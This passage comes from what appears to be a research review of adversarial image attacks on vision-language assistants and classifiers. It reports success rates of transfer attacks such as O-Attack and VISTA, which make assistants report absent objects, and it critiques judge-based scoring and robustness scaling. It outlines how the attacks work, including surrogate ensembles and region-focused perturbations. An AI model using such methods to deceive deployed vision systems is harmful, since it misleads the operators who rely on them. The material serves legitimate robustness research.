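Liu and colleagues measured how success grows with the number of surrogates, using up to 64 ordinary image classifiers and a budget of 8/255. Their results fit a simple rule,

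$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C$$

in which α depends on the target model and C on the details of the attack. Every doubling of T adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two. The rule has to break down eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

With ordinary methods, adding more surrogates stopped helping because their gradients conflicted and cancelled out. The linear growth appeared only with methods that search for directions the surrogates share. O-Attack's variance penalty serves a similar purpose.

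Liu and colleagues then used 12 CLIP encoders to attack assistants current in 2024. At 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned a nonexistent cat 99% of the time and a nonexistent car 52% of the time. Averaged over five target objects, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o 86% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% of the time.

Two years later, O-Attack needed far fewer than 60 models. With one surrogate, it averaged 60.0% on the six assistants in the table, already better than FOA-Attack's 46.2% with three. Two surrogates gave 70% to 75%, depending on the pair, and three gave 81.4%. A fourth added less than a point, but it was another version of a surrogate already in use, so it may have contributed little new information.

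### Evidence that transfer is harder than it looks

Lowering the perturbation limit from 16/255 to 8/255 cuts O-Attack's average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%, and its success rate on Kimi K2.5 from 79.7% to 25.0%. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop on GPT-4o, from 86% to 47%. White-box attackers can steer some open models almost every time at 4/255. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes attacks harder, because exploiting features that many models share seems to require larger changes than exploiting the quirks of a single model. How much this protects a system depends on whether the attacker has to keep the changes small. All of these tests sent the altered files straight to the models, without printing and photographing them.

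*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict O-Attack's results. The team looked for images that would break the safety training of models other than those they had attacked, but failed to find them. Nie and colleagues themselves cite the paper as evidence that attacks often lose much of their effect on unfamiliar models.

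The two results are compatible because a jailbreak has to do more than O-Attack. It must make the language model produce a reply that its training discourages, and language models may differ widely in what makes them do so. O-Attack only has to make the encoder represent one picture like another, and the language model can then describe what it receives as usual. On this reading, false perceptions transfer more easily than control over behaviour, and a false perception is enough to mislead a system that identifies vehicles.

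Independent tests of the same attack disagree. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 16/255 and succeeded 9% of the time. Nie and colleagues succeeded 42.8% of the time on the same model with the same budget. Nie and colleagues used a stricter scoring rule, so scoring can't explain their higher rate. Chance can't explain a gap this large either, even though Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used only 100 image pairs. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy shrank their images to 224 by 224 pixels and may have used different surrogates, and either could have contributed to the gap.

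The disagreement affects which assistant looks safest. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5 96% of the time, which made Claude seem far more robust. In the O-Attack paper, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.4 29.1% of the time, less often than on Claude. Neither ranking is very reliable. Wang, Ge and colleagues found a related problem in research on classifiers, where some published attacks did not beat older ones when tested under equal conditions.

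In both papers, however, the strongest attack fooled Sonnet 4.6 more than half the time at 16/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own method, VISTA, covers parts of a picture, asks an open model to describe what is left, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that change the description most when covered. It succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Sonnet 4.6, without querying those models.

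A search in early December 2026 found no published test of these attacks on the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5 series. The best clue to whether newer models are more robust is *Grounding-Driven Attack*, which tested one untargeted attack with three CLIP surrogates on two generations of OpenAI model. The attack succeeded 80.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 81.7% on GPT-5.4, which gives no sign that the newer model is more robust. Both rates would probably be lower under a strict 8/255 limit, because the method treats that budget as an average over the image and lets important regions exceed it. The comparison still holds because the same attack was used on both models.

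### Whether longer reasoning helps

Recent assistants can reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does. A model with time to examine a picture for inconsistencies might notice the deception. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for this in January 2025. They gave a version of o1 the images that Dong and colleagues had made to fool Bard, along with a list of possible labels, and accuracy rose as the model used more computation for reasoning.

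That experiment was a fairly easy test. The images dated from 2023 and were not designed to fool o1, and the list of labels ruled out most wrong answers. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered images, so at least part of the gain may have come from better general classification rather than resistance to attack.

Nie and colleagues tested newer models at five levels of reasoning effort against a stronger attack, and found no consistent benefit from more reasoning. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high effort. In one case, the attack failed when the model answered directly and succeeded when it reasoned first. The rates are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 images. Chance could easily produce a six-point difference in a sample that small, so these results don't show that reasoning makes models easier to fool.

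Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results support the same conclusion. VISTA succeeded on Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time in its normal mode and 60% with extended thinking. With 100 pairs, that difference is again too small to mean much. VISTA also succeeded 81% of the time on o3, a successor to o1.

This is probably because of how these assistants are designed. If the language model gets its information about the picture only from the encoder, it can't check the original pixels. When the encoder's output consistently describes geese, careful reasoning will produce a more detailed description of geese. Reasoning should help more when traces of the original remain, as with the duck and the toy fire engine. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) makes the related argument that extra computation helps when the contents of the attacked image are close enough to the model's training data. Adversarial fine-tuning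 can bring them closer, but the paper predicts that models with little of it will benefit little from extra computation at 16/255, the budget in most of the tests here.

### A weakness in common

These attacks seem to work better when the target's image encoder is closely related to the surrogate's, but they don't seem to require it. Their success on commercial assistants therefore may not mean that the assistants secretly contain a CLIP encoder. With a single CLIP surrogate, *Grounding-Driven Attack* succeeded 55.4% of the time on LLaVA, which uses a closely related encoder, and 39.0% and 41.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, whose encoders differ more. O-Attack's results on 14 further models ranged from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite to 95.5% on LLaVA-1.6, so architecture or training considerably affects the outcome even when it doesn't prevent the attack.

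Different models may not share a weakness, since their encoders can give weight to different regions of an image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared the fifth of each image to which LLaVA gave most weight with the fifth that mattered most to a CLIP encoder. The intersection of the two regions was 0.112 of their union, almost the same as the 0.111 expected for two regions chosen at random.

VISTA can find vulnerable image regions by questioning either the victim model or an unrelated open model, Qwen3-VL. Using Qwen3-VL instead of the victim lowered the attack's success rate by only four to six percentage points on the three commercial assistants. On Claude, removing this guidance altogether cut the success rate from 70% to 19%. Models from different companies evidently rely on similar parts of a picture when they describe it, perhaps because they learned from similar images and captions.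 If so, a company that replaced CLIP with a private encoder trained on the same kind of data would keep much of the weakness.

Comparing assistants with task-specific systems requires considering how closely the attacker's surrogates resemble the target. Using ordinary classifiers as surrogates, Liu and colleagues made three other classifiers report a car or a ship between 58% and 79% of the time at 8/255. Three VLMs resisted perturbations from the same surrogates better. The most resistant was Microsoft's Phi-3-Vision, which gives some independent support to Zini and colleagues' view that its successor is robust. But the VLMs' advantage may come from the choice of surrogates, since CLIP encoders resemble a VLM much more closely than classifiers do. An attacker can download CLIP encoders for free to target an assistant, but would first have to find or build a similar model to target a detector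 that a contractor trained on private photographs.

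## How attacks are scored when the model answers in free text

Every success rate for an attack on an assistant depends on a judgment about whether two sentences describe the same thing. Tests of classifiers avoid this judgment because labels such as "ambulance" and "tank" are either identical or different. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly under every attack within the budget.

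An image can be described correctly in more than one way. "A tank on a dirt road" and "an armoured vehicle outdoors" can both be right about the same photograph, while "a truck on a dirt road" gets most of the scene right but misidentifies the vehicle, which is the part that matters. To compute something like robust accuracy, a researcher has to measure similarity instead of comparing labels, then decide how much similarity counts as correct.

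### Scores based on wording

CIDEr compares captions by counting the short runs of words they share, giving more weight to rarer ones. Very low scores are easy to interpret. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA's score on COCO photographs fell from 121.6 to 7.9 at a budget of 2/255, not far above the score of about 3 for mismatched human captions. Middle scores are less informative, because a 60 could come from captions that are all half right or from a mixture of excellent captions and nonsense. CIDEr can also understate a serious mistake, since "a tank parked on a road" and "an ambulance parked on a road" share most of their words.

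Questions with short answers are easier to score. Exact match requires the model's answer to be identical to the reference answer. Soft accuracy, in its usual form for VQAv2, gives a third of the credit for each of ten people who gave the same answer as the model, up to full credit for three or more. O-Attack lowered average exact match across six commercial models from 50.3% to 12.1%, and soft accuracy fell by roughly the same proportion.

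Both measures penalise correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Nie and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a soft accuracy of 45.2% on unaltered pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 76.7% for the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 on questions from the same collection, VQAv2. Much of this difference probably comes from phrasing, because LLaVA's training included VQAv2, which taught it to give the short answers that the scoring expects.

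A low starting score also makes damage hard to compare across models. Under O-Attack, Claude kept only 16% of its original soft accuracy and Qwen 3.5 kept 26%, but Claude looks more robust when damage is measured in points, because it lost 38 and Qwen lost 58.

The cosine similarity of the two sentences' embeddings is less affected by paraphrase. But it has no natural cut-off, and sentences about different vehicles on similar roads may still have similar embeddings. Comparing the altered picture's embedding with the target's would be circular, because most of these attacks increase that similarity.

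### Two judge protocols

Most recent papers on attacking assistants use a language model as the judge. In the O-Attack protocol, the attacked model captions the altered picture and the target picture separately. The judge sees only the two captions and returns a score from 0 to 1. It is instructed to focus on the main subject, ignore fine details and tolerate extra information that doesn't contradict the other caption. A score up to 0.2 means unrelated subjects, 0.3 to 0.5 a shared theme, 0.5 to 0.7 the same subject with details missing, and 1 nearly the same meaning. The attack counts as successful if the score is above 0.5.

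Using the model's own caption of the target as the reference accounts for how that model names things. If a model calls every ambulance a van, the judge looks for a van. But the protocol ignores the original picture, so a caption that mentions both the original and the target, such as Gemini's description of a duck superimposed over a toy, can count as a success.

In the Thales study, Zini and colleagues used Granite-4.0-micro as a judge to compare one-sentence descriptions of the pictures. It returned only "true" or "false". For a targeted attack, it returned "true" if the descriptions of the altered and target pictures shared a main idea, object or action. For an untargeted attack, it returned "true" if the descriptions of the altered and original pictures had a different main idea, object or action.

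The word "or" makes both tests easier for an attack to pass. "A soldier driving a tank" and "a soldier driving a truck" share an action but not an object, so a judge that followed the instructions literally would answer "true" to both prompts. The verdict is also only yes or no, so other researchers have no score to check against a stricter threshold.

### Moving the threshold

With a numerical judge, the success rate at a threshold τ is the share of the N scores $s_i$ that exceed it:

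$$\text{success}(\tau)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i>\tau\}$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero when it is false. Suppose one attack's five altered pictures score 0.9, 0.6, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack succeeds 60% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 20% of the time at 0.7, and its mean score is 0.49. A second attack's pictures score 0.8, 0.75, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. It succeeds 40% of the time at either threshold, and its mean score is 0.55. The first attack is better at a threshold of 0.5, but the second is better at 0.7 and on the mean.

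Success rate and mean similarity ranked two attacks differently on Qwen 3.5 at a budget of 12/255. MPCAttack had the higher success rate, 75% against 71% for O-Attack, but O-Attack had the higher mean similarity, 0.636 against 0.619. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Larger differences between attacks seem to hold when the threshold changes. Nie and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models, and O-Attack stayed ahead of FOA-Attack over most of the range. Kwak and colleagues found that their attack still led at a threshold of 0.8, though its average success rate was only 19%, compared with 11% for M-Attack and FOA-Attack. So a threshold of 0.5 may be good enough to decide which attack is stronger. It is a much weaker guide to how often a system would report an ambulance, which a direct check for ambulances in the output would measure better.

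Papers also differ on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a success. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same judge prompt as Nie and colleagues but counted 0.5 as a success. The prompt is ambiguous because it lists 0.5 both as the top of the range for "related but not highly similar" and as the bottom of the range for "same subject".

### One answer, two verdicts

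The attacker's goal can matter more than the threshold. Suppose the original picture shows a tank on a dirt road and the target shows an ambulance. Reasonable judges would probably score these invented descriptions as follows:

| Description of the altered picture | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| "An ambulance on a road" | Success | Success |
| "A truck on a dirt road" | Failure | Success |
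| "An armoured vehicle on a dirt road" | Failure | Failure |
| "An ambulance next to a tank" | Probably success | Depends on the judge |
| "I can't help with this image" | Failure | Success, unless refusals count separately |

If a model under attack usually gives an answer that is neither correct nor the attacker's target, it looks robust under targeted scoring and vulnerable under untargeted scoring. This may have happened with Phi-3.5-Vision, whose answers Zini and colleagues could usually disrupt but rarely direct to a chosen target.

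Refusals create the same problem. Targeted attacks on a cautious model that refuses to describe unclear pictures will have a low success rate, even if the model recognises nothing correctly. Untargeted scoring counts the same refusals as successful attacks, even though an operator who gets no answer may be safer than one who gets a false answer. Counting refusals separately, on altered and unaltered pictures, avoids both distortions.

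### Mistakes that the attack did not cause

Models also make mistakes on unaltered pictures, and some scoring rules count these as successful attacks. *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 models on 832 multiple-choice questions about driving, robot arms and other physical scenes, and counted any wrong answer as a success for the attack. PhysPatch, an attack that alters only limited regions of the picture, had a 33.0% success rate under this rule. But the models answered 32.9% of the questions wrongly with no attack, so PhysPatch had essentially no effect on average.

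This rule also makes weaker models look more vulnerable. PhysPatch was scored as successful on 40.1% of questions for Cosmos-Reason1-7B and 27.5% for Qwen3.5-122B, but their error rates without an attack were nearly the same, at 40.4% and 27.2%.

One remedy is to score only the items that the model first got right. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) does this for image-text retrieval, counting the originally correct matches that fall out of the top results after the attack. But each model is then scored on a different set of items, and a weak model may keep only the easy ones. As a second remedy, Lou and colleagues also measure how often a model under attack picks the attacker's chosen wrong answer and subtract how often it picks that answer with no attack. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on 400 questions, FOA-Attack produced wrong answers 49.5% of the time but raised the rate of the chosen wrong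 answer by only 19.1 points. PhysPatch raised that rate by 0.2 points.

A crude baseline that visibly blends 30% of the target picture into the original produced wrong answers 44.8% of the time across the 13 models, nearly as often as FOA-Attack (48.1%).

The multiple-choice format made scoring more reliable and easier to check than it is for free descriptions. Lou and colleagues used a language model only to extract the chosen answer from each response, and a simple rule-based program agreed with it 99.65% of the time.

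### How far to trust the judge

Shahgir and colleagues had two judges, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, score the same 36,000 pairs of captions. The scores had a correlation of 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.116 higher on average, and a constant difference does not affect correlation. On one set of 1,000 image pairs, switching from Qwen-3.8-27B to GPT-6.1 Terra raised the same attack's average success rate on six open models from 72.6% to 82.4%. On another set, with images from a different collection, the rate rose from 53.6% to 68.6%.

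The choice of judge affected the scores more than the improvement being tested. Shahgir and colleagues trained a network, SPARK, to give existing attacks a better starting point than random noise. On the first set, SPARK added 3.7 percentage points under one judge and 2.9 under the other, while changing the judge added almost ten. Qwen-3.8's scores also ranked Qwen3-VL as the most vulnerable model, followed by InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, while GPT-6.1 Terra's scores reversed that order.

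Agreement between two language models doesn't show that either matches human judgment. Zini and colleagues report no human check of their judge, and Shahgir and colleagues compared their judges only with each other. The best human evidence comes from a related problem, judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on the output of attacked models. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the one a judge scores highest were especially good at exploiting the judge's mistakes.

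Those results probably exaggerate the problem for captions. An automated judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals. Deciding whether a caption mentions geese is also easier than deciding whether a hedged answer is harmful. Still, captions produced under attack can be strange mixtures of two scenes, and a judge that works well on ordinary captions may do worse on these.

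*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) separates two kinds of mistake, using 596 answers with human labels. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that people confirm, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds. Three general-purpose language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Both papers recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. That removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones the judge missed. A full correction also divides by recall:

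$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

If a judge marks 30% of answers as successful attacks, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, correcting for precision alone gives 27%, but the true rate is 45%. Precision depends on how common real successes are, so the human labels have to come from the attack under test. They also have to include answers the judge marked as failures, so that recall can be estimated.

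### Prompts, chance and the worst case

Small choices in the set-up can also change the results. Shahgir and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, a limit that may force a model to leave out either the false object or the remaining traces of the real one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depended heavily on both the prompt template and the model used as the judge.

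Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same picture can produce different descriptions. This randomness hardly affects averages over many pictures. When Shahgir and colleagues collected new answers to one attack on six models and 1,000 image pairs, the success rate changed only from 53.4% to 53.2%. The choice of pictures is a bigger source of error in small tests. With a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points for 100 pictures and about three for 1,000.

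Testing two attacks on the same pictures allows a more precise comparison, because only the pictures on which their results differ matter. Shahgir and colleagues ran 42 of these paired tests and corrected for that number. On InternVL3.5, with 600 attack steps, a gain of 1.7 points across 3,000 pairs was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

An average can also understate what a persistent attacker could do. If two attacks each succeed on half the pictures, but on different halves, an attacker who can try both succeeds on every picture. Carlini and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture across all attacks before averaging. Wang and colleagues partly do this by running a second, more precise attack only on pictures that survived the first. For captioning, a picture survives if the caption's CIDEr score stays above a threshold chosen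 by the researcher, so even the worst-case result depends on that choice.

Repeated answers raise a similar issue. If a picture fools a model in 30% of its answers and the answers are independent, at least one of five will be wrong 83% of the time. This matters more if the system acts on any single answer than if it acts on the majority.

### What a credible result has to disclose

Published success rates also disagree for M-Attack-V2, as they do for M-Attack. At 16/255 with 300 steps, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against InternVL3.5 in 84.1% of Nie and colleagues' tests and 55.2% of Shahgir and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different images and surrogates, and possibly different judges, so it is impossible to tell from these rates alone how much each difference contributed to the gap.

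This makes it hard to say whether newer assistants are more robust. Shahgir and colleagues also attacked the latest commercial generation, although the search in early December had suggested that no published tests of it existed. Their strongest attack succeeded 36.8% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT-6.1 Sol figure is less than half of O-Attack's 77.2% on GPT-5.4, but this is weak evidence of progress because the attacks, pictures and scoring set-ups differed.

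Raw responses are the most useful thing to publish, because other researchers can then apply their own judge and threshold. Nie and colleagues say that reproducing an evaluation also requires the image pairs, random seeds, exact model versions and generation settings, and that a company can change a commercial model without notice. Publishing the judge's name, prompt and individual scores would let readers check how much the result depends on the judge.

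A credible paper should also report the error rate with no attack, the number of refusals, and both targeted and untargeted results for the same pictures. It should give the judge's precision and recall on a random, human-labelled sample of attacked answers, and it should check the target pictures. When two people inspected a sample of Lou and colleagues' generated target pictures, only 84.9% clearly showed the intended mistake, so some attacks may have failed because the target picture was poor.

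## Comparisons across architectures and model sizes

Because image classifiers are easier to score than assistants, they supply most of the evidence on how robustness depends on architecture and size.

Foundation models usually differ from older task-specific networks in both architecture and size. Many of the older networks are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image, so each unit in their early layers responds only to neighbouring pixels. Most recent encoders, including the most accurate version of CLIP, are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them through self-attention. These encoders also tend to have more parameters and to learn from far more images.

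### Transformers and convolutional networks

Soon after vision transformers appeared, researchers reported that they were harder to fool than convolutional neural networks (CNNs). Shao and colleagues suggested in 2021 that convolutions themselves might make a network more vulnerable. Bai, Mei and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that these studies had compared small CNNs with much larger transformers and trained the two differently. A typical test compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer of about 86 million.

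Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a CNN, with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and almost exactly the same accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs. They attacked both with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 of the pixel range, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the CNN 17.8%. But that limit is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. When the limit was raised to 4/255, both models' accuracy fell to zero.

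The team then trained both networks on attacked images. DeiT-S kept 35.50% accuracy under perturbations of up to 4/255, while ResNet-50 kept only 26.41%. The gap came from a minor design choice, the activation function, which is the simple curve each unit applies to its input. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while transformers use a smooth alternative called GELU. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%. Adversarial training relies on gradients, and ReLU's corner seems to make them less useful.

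Using the same training set-up for both models could also have favoured the CNN. The set-up that worked for ResNet-50 left DeiT-S with about 4% accuracy against a five-step attack. Accuracy rose to about 44% when Bai and colleagues introduced random distortions of the training images gradually instead of all at once.

In one comparison, which used visible adversarial patches covering up to a tenth of the image, the transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the CNN ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. However, DeiT-S had been trained on images with pieces of other images pasted over them, and similar training raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 52.4%.

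The transformer still did better on unfamiliar images that nobody had optimised to fool either network, scoring 9.0 points higher on ImageNet-A and 4.7 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of pictures with altered textures. In further tests, most of this advantage came from self-attention itself.

Later studies of attacks have not settled whether transformers or CNNs are more robust. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which ordinarily trained transformers were not necessarily more robust than CNNs, and a 2024 study in which a new training method made transformers more robust. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a survey of how transformers fail, transformers lose more accuracy than CNNs when an attacker subtly shifts the phase of an image's frequency components, which determines where edges and textures appear.

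In *Beyond Accuracy*, the largest recent comparison, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet classifiers. To measure adversarial robustness, they attacked each model at 8/255, once with one gradient step and once with ten. They divided the accuracy after each attack by the model's accuracy on unaltered images, then took the geometric mean of the two ratios. Among recent models of nearly equal size, transformers scored 0.20 and CNNs 0.11, but this difference was not statistically significant at even the loosest of the paper's three thresholds. Transformers also scored higher on corrupted images (0.69 against 0.62) and on unfamiliar styles (0.62 against 0.54), and both of those differences were significant at the strictest threshold.

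The adversarial scores also look too high. Ordinary models should score close to zero at 8/255, since Bai and colleagues reduced two of them to zero accuracy at half that budget. Yet one CLIP model scored 0.32, and networks trained with a long modern recipe but no attacked images scored 0.47, almost as high as the 0.52 for a set of adversarially trained networks. The attack probably missed many successful perturbations. The geometric mean also raises the scores, because a model that keeps 40% of its accuracy after one attack step and 10% after ten scores 0.20. Hesse and colleagues say that AutoAttack led them to very similar conclusions, so their rankings may be more reliable than the scores.

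### The RobustBench standings

RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard for defended classifiers, ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leaders as of mid-2026:

| Images and budget | Leading model | Architecture | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | CNN | 75.28% | 93.6% |
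| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | CNN | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | Transformer | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All three use adversarial training and MeanSparse, a modification made after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may not include the best current methods.

The transformer's first place on ImageNet is weak evidence that its architecture is more robust. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report AutoAttack results for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 photographs. Swin-L, a transformer, kept 62.3% accuracy, and ConvNeXt-L, a CNN of almost the same size, kept 60.1%. With that many photographs, the gap could be due to chance. The smaller models did much worse. A transformer with 87 million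 parameters kept 49.7%, and a CNN with 45 million kept 42.2%. Some of that difference may come from training, since the smallest model had a shorter and simpler schedule.

The leaderboard is also a poor guide to foundation models, because 29 of its 30 ImageNet entries used no additional training data. It can show what adversarial training achieves on ImageNet alone, but not what broad pretraining adds. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 30 models scored on average 8.5 points lower on these images than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

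Even the leading models can misclassify pictures that people recognise. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of their four models disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be 50%, because each answer could match only one of the two disagreeing models, but individual models could have scored higher or lower. Swin-L matched people no more often than the less robust ResNet-101.

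A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who can change a whole scene, without a limit on pixel changes, might be able to exploit such differences.

Mixing architectures may offer more protection than choosing the more robust one. *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that perturbations don't easily transfer between CNNs and transformers, so combining both in one system can make transfer attacks much harder. The combination should help least against an attacker who computes perturbations on both kinds of model at once, since attacks generally transfer better when they use more surrogates.

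### Larger models and more training images

Size has a clearer effect, at least on some kinds of test. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered pictures in six ways:

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness
- semi-transparent circles, squares and similar masks
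- a second, more varied set of geometric masks
- objects cut out and placed on artificial backgrounds
- noise, blur, weather and other common corruptions
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of familiar objects

The success rate was the share of pictures a model got wrong after the change, out of those it had first got right. Averaged over the six categories, it fell steadily as the number of parameters N rose:

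$$\text{success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N$$

The fitted line gives a success rate of 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. A separate line for training data falls 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in the number of images.

The effects of model size and training data overlap because larger models are usually trained on more data. In this sample, the correlation between size and data was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of size barely changed, at 12.5 points per tenfold increase, but the effect of data fell almost to zero, at 0.46 points.

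The amount of training data may matter more than that figure suggests. Two CLIP models of the same design and size, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images, had average success rates of 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. This is only one pair, but it separates the effect of data from that of size more cleanly than a line fitted through 36 very different models.

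CLIP models mostly did worse than expected from the amount of data they were trained on. Zimmerli and colleagues blame the poor quality of captioned images from the web. Another possible reason is that the CLIP models classified zero-shot, while the other models had trained on ImageNet labels. The best model was the largest DINOv2, an encoder from Meta that learns from images without captions. It had a success rate of 10.3% after training on a curated set of 142 million images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

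Despite the paper's title, the attacker had no access to gradients and didn't optimise any of these alterations against the model under test. The results are therefore closer to corruption robustness than to adversarial robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define the terms. Zimmerli and colleagues say that future work should use gradient-based attacks to check whether the trends hold.

The averages also understate what an adversary could do with the same masks. For one of the best CLIP models, the average success rate was 18.5%, but one pattern of overlapping polygons succeeded 62.2% of the time, and an attacker would use that pattern every time. The attacker might not need access to the exact model to choose it, because the same mask tended to do the most damage throughout a model family.

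### Gradient attacks on ordinary large models

DINOv2 did best in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, so its results under gradient attacks are especially informative. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three sizes of the model at a budget of 3/255. The task was to find other photographs of the same building in a collection from Oxford. The score was mean average precision, which is 100 when every correct photograph ranks ahead of the incorrect ones.

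| DINOv2 parameters | Score on unaltered images | Score under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.46 | 0.46 |
| 86 million | 88.17 | 0.46 |
| 300 million | 88.91 | 0.46 |

Zimmerli and colleagues' trend line would predict a drop in attack success from about 43% to 28% between the smallest and largest of these models. Under a gradient attack, however, the larger model had no advantage. Size might still help at a lower budget, because the score under this attack was so close to zero that it left no room for differences to appear. Under another attack in the same test, scores improved very slightly with size, from 0.63 to 0.87 to 1.56.

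*Beyond Classification* (2025) found the same contrast within a single model. The smallest DINOv2 model handled blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale well, but failed on every measure under a basic gradient attack.

Some evidence suggests that DINOv2 can be more resistant. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images, and no attack on the detector built on DINOv2 succeeded more than 62% of the time, even with full access to the model. The paper suggests that the model's gradients may be smoother and therefore less useful to an attacker. That would slow down gradient attacks, but the perturbations they search for could still exist. The detectors also only had to separate real images from fake ones, which is very different from finding a matching photograph.

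In Hesse and colleagues' much larger sample, models with more parameters tended to have higher adversarial scores. But when transformers were trained on roughly ten times as many images, their adversarial score fell from 0.21 to 0.17, while their corruption score rose from 0.69 to 0.75. Vision-language models such as CLIP had an adversarial score of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for similar image encoders trained on labels, even though they lost almost no accuracy on unfamiliar styles. The evidence for both of these differences in adversarial score is weak, and the attack was probably weak too. Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness had no statistically significant correlation with robustness to corruption or to unfamiliar styles.

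For assistants, a model's total size can be misleading in any case, since large and small versions may share an encoder.

### Scaling adversarial training

Adversarial training changes how much a larger model can gain, but the gains are expensive. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CNNs on CIFAR-10, varying their size, the number of attack steps in training and several other choices. They took the best accuracy under AutoAttack at each level of training compute and fitted a curve:

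$$\text{accuracy} \propto (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

Multiplying compute by ten multiplies accuracy by only $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, which would raise a model from 60% to about 61.4%. Reaching 70% from 60% would take about five million times the compute, but the exponent is rounded, so the true figure could be very different.

That curve is probably too pessimistic, because the experiments supplemented CIFAR-10 with at most a million synthetic images. Larger models and longer training help less when images are limited, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra data made scaling more effective. They also had trouble reproducing earlier work, getting 59.92% accuracy from a set-up with a published accuracy of 63.58%. Other researchers had reached 71% by then.

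Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, increased model size and data together, using image generators to make up to 300 million new training pictures. For perfect synthetic data, their law takes the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is the model's error on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows, but E remains however large both become.

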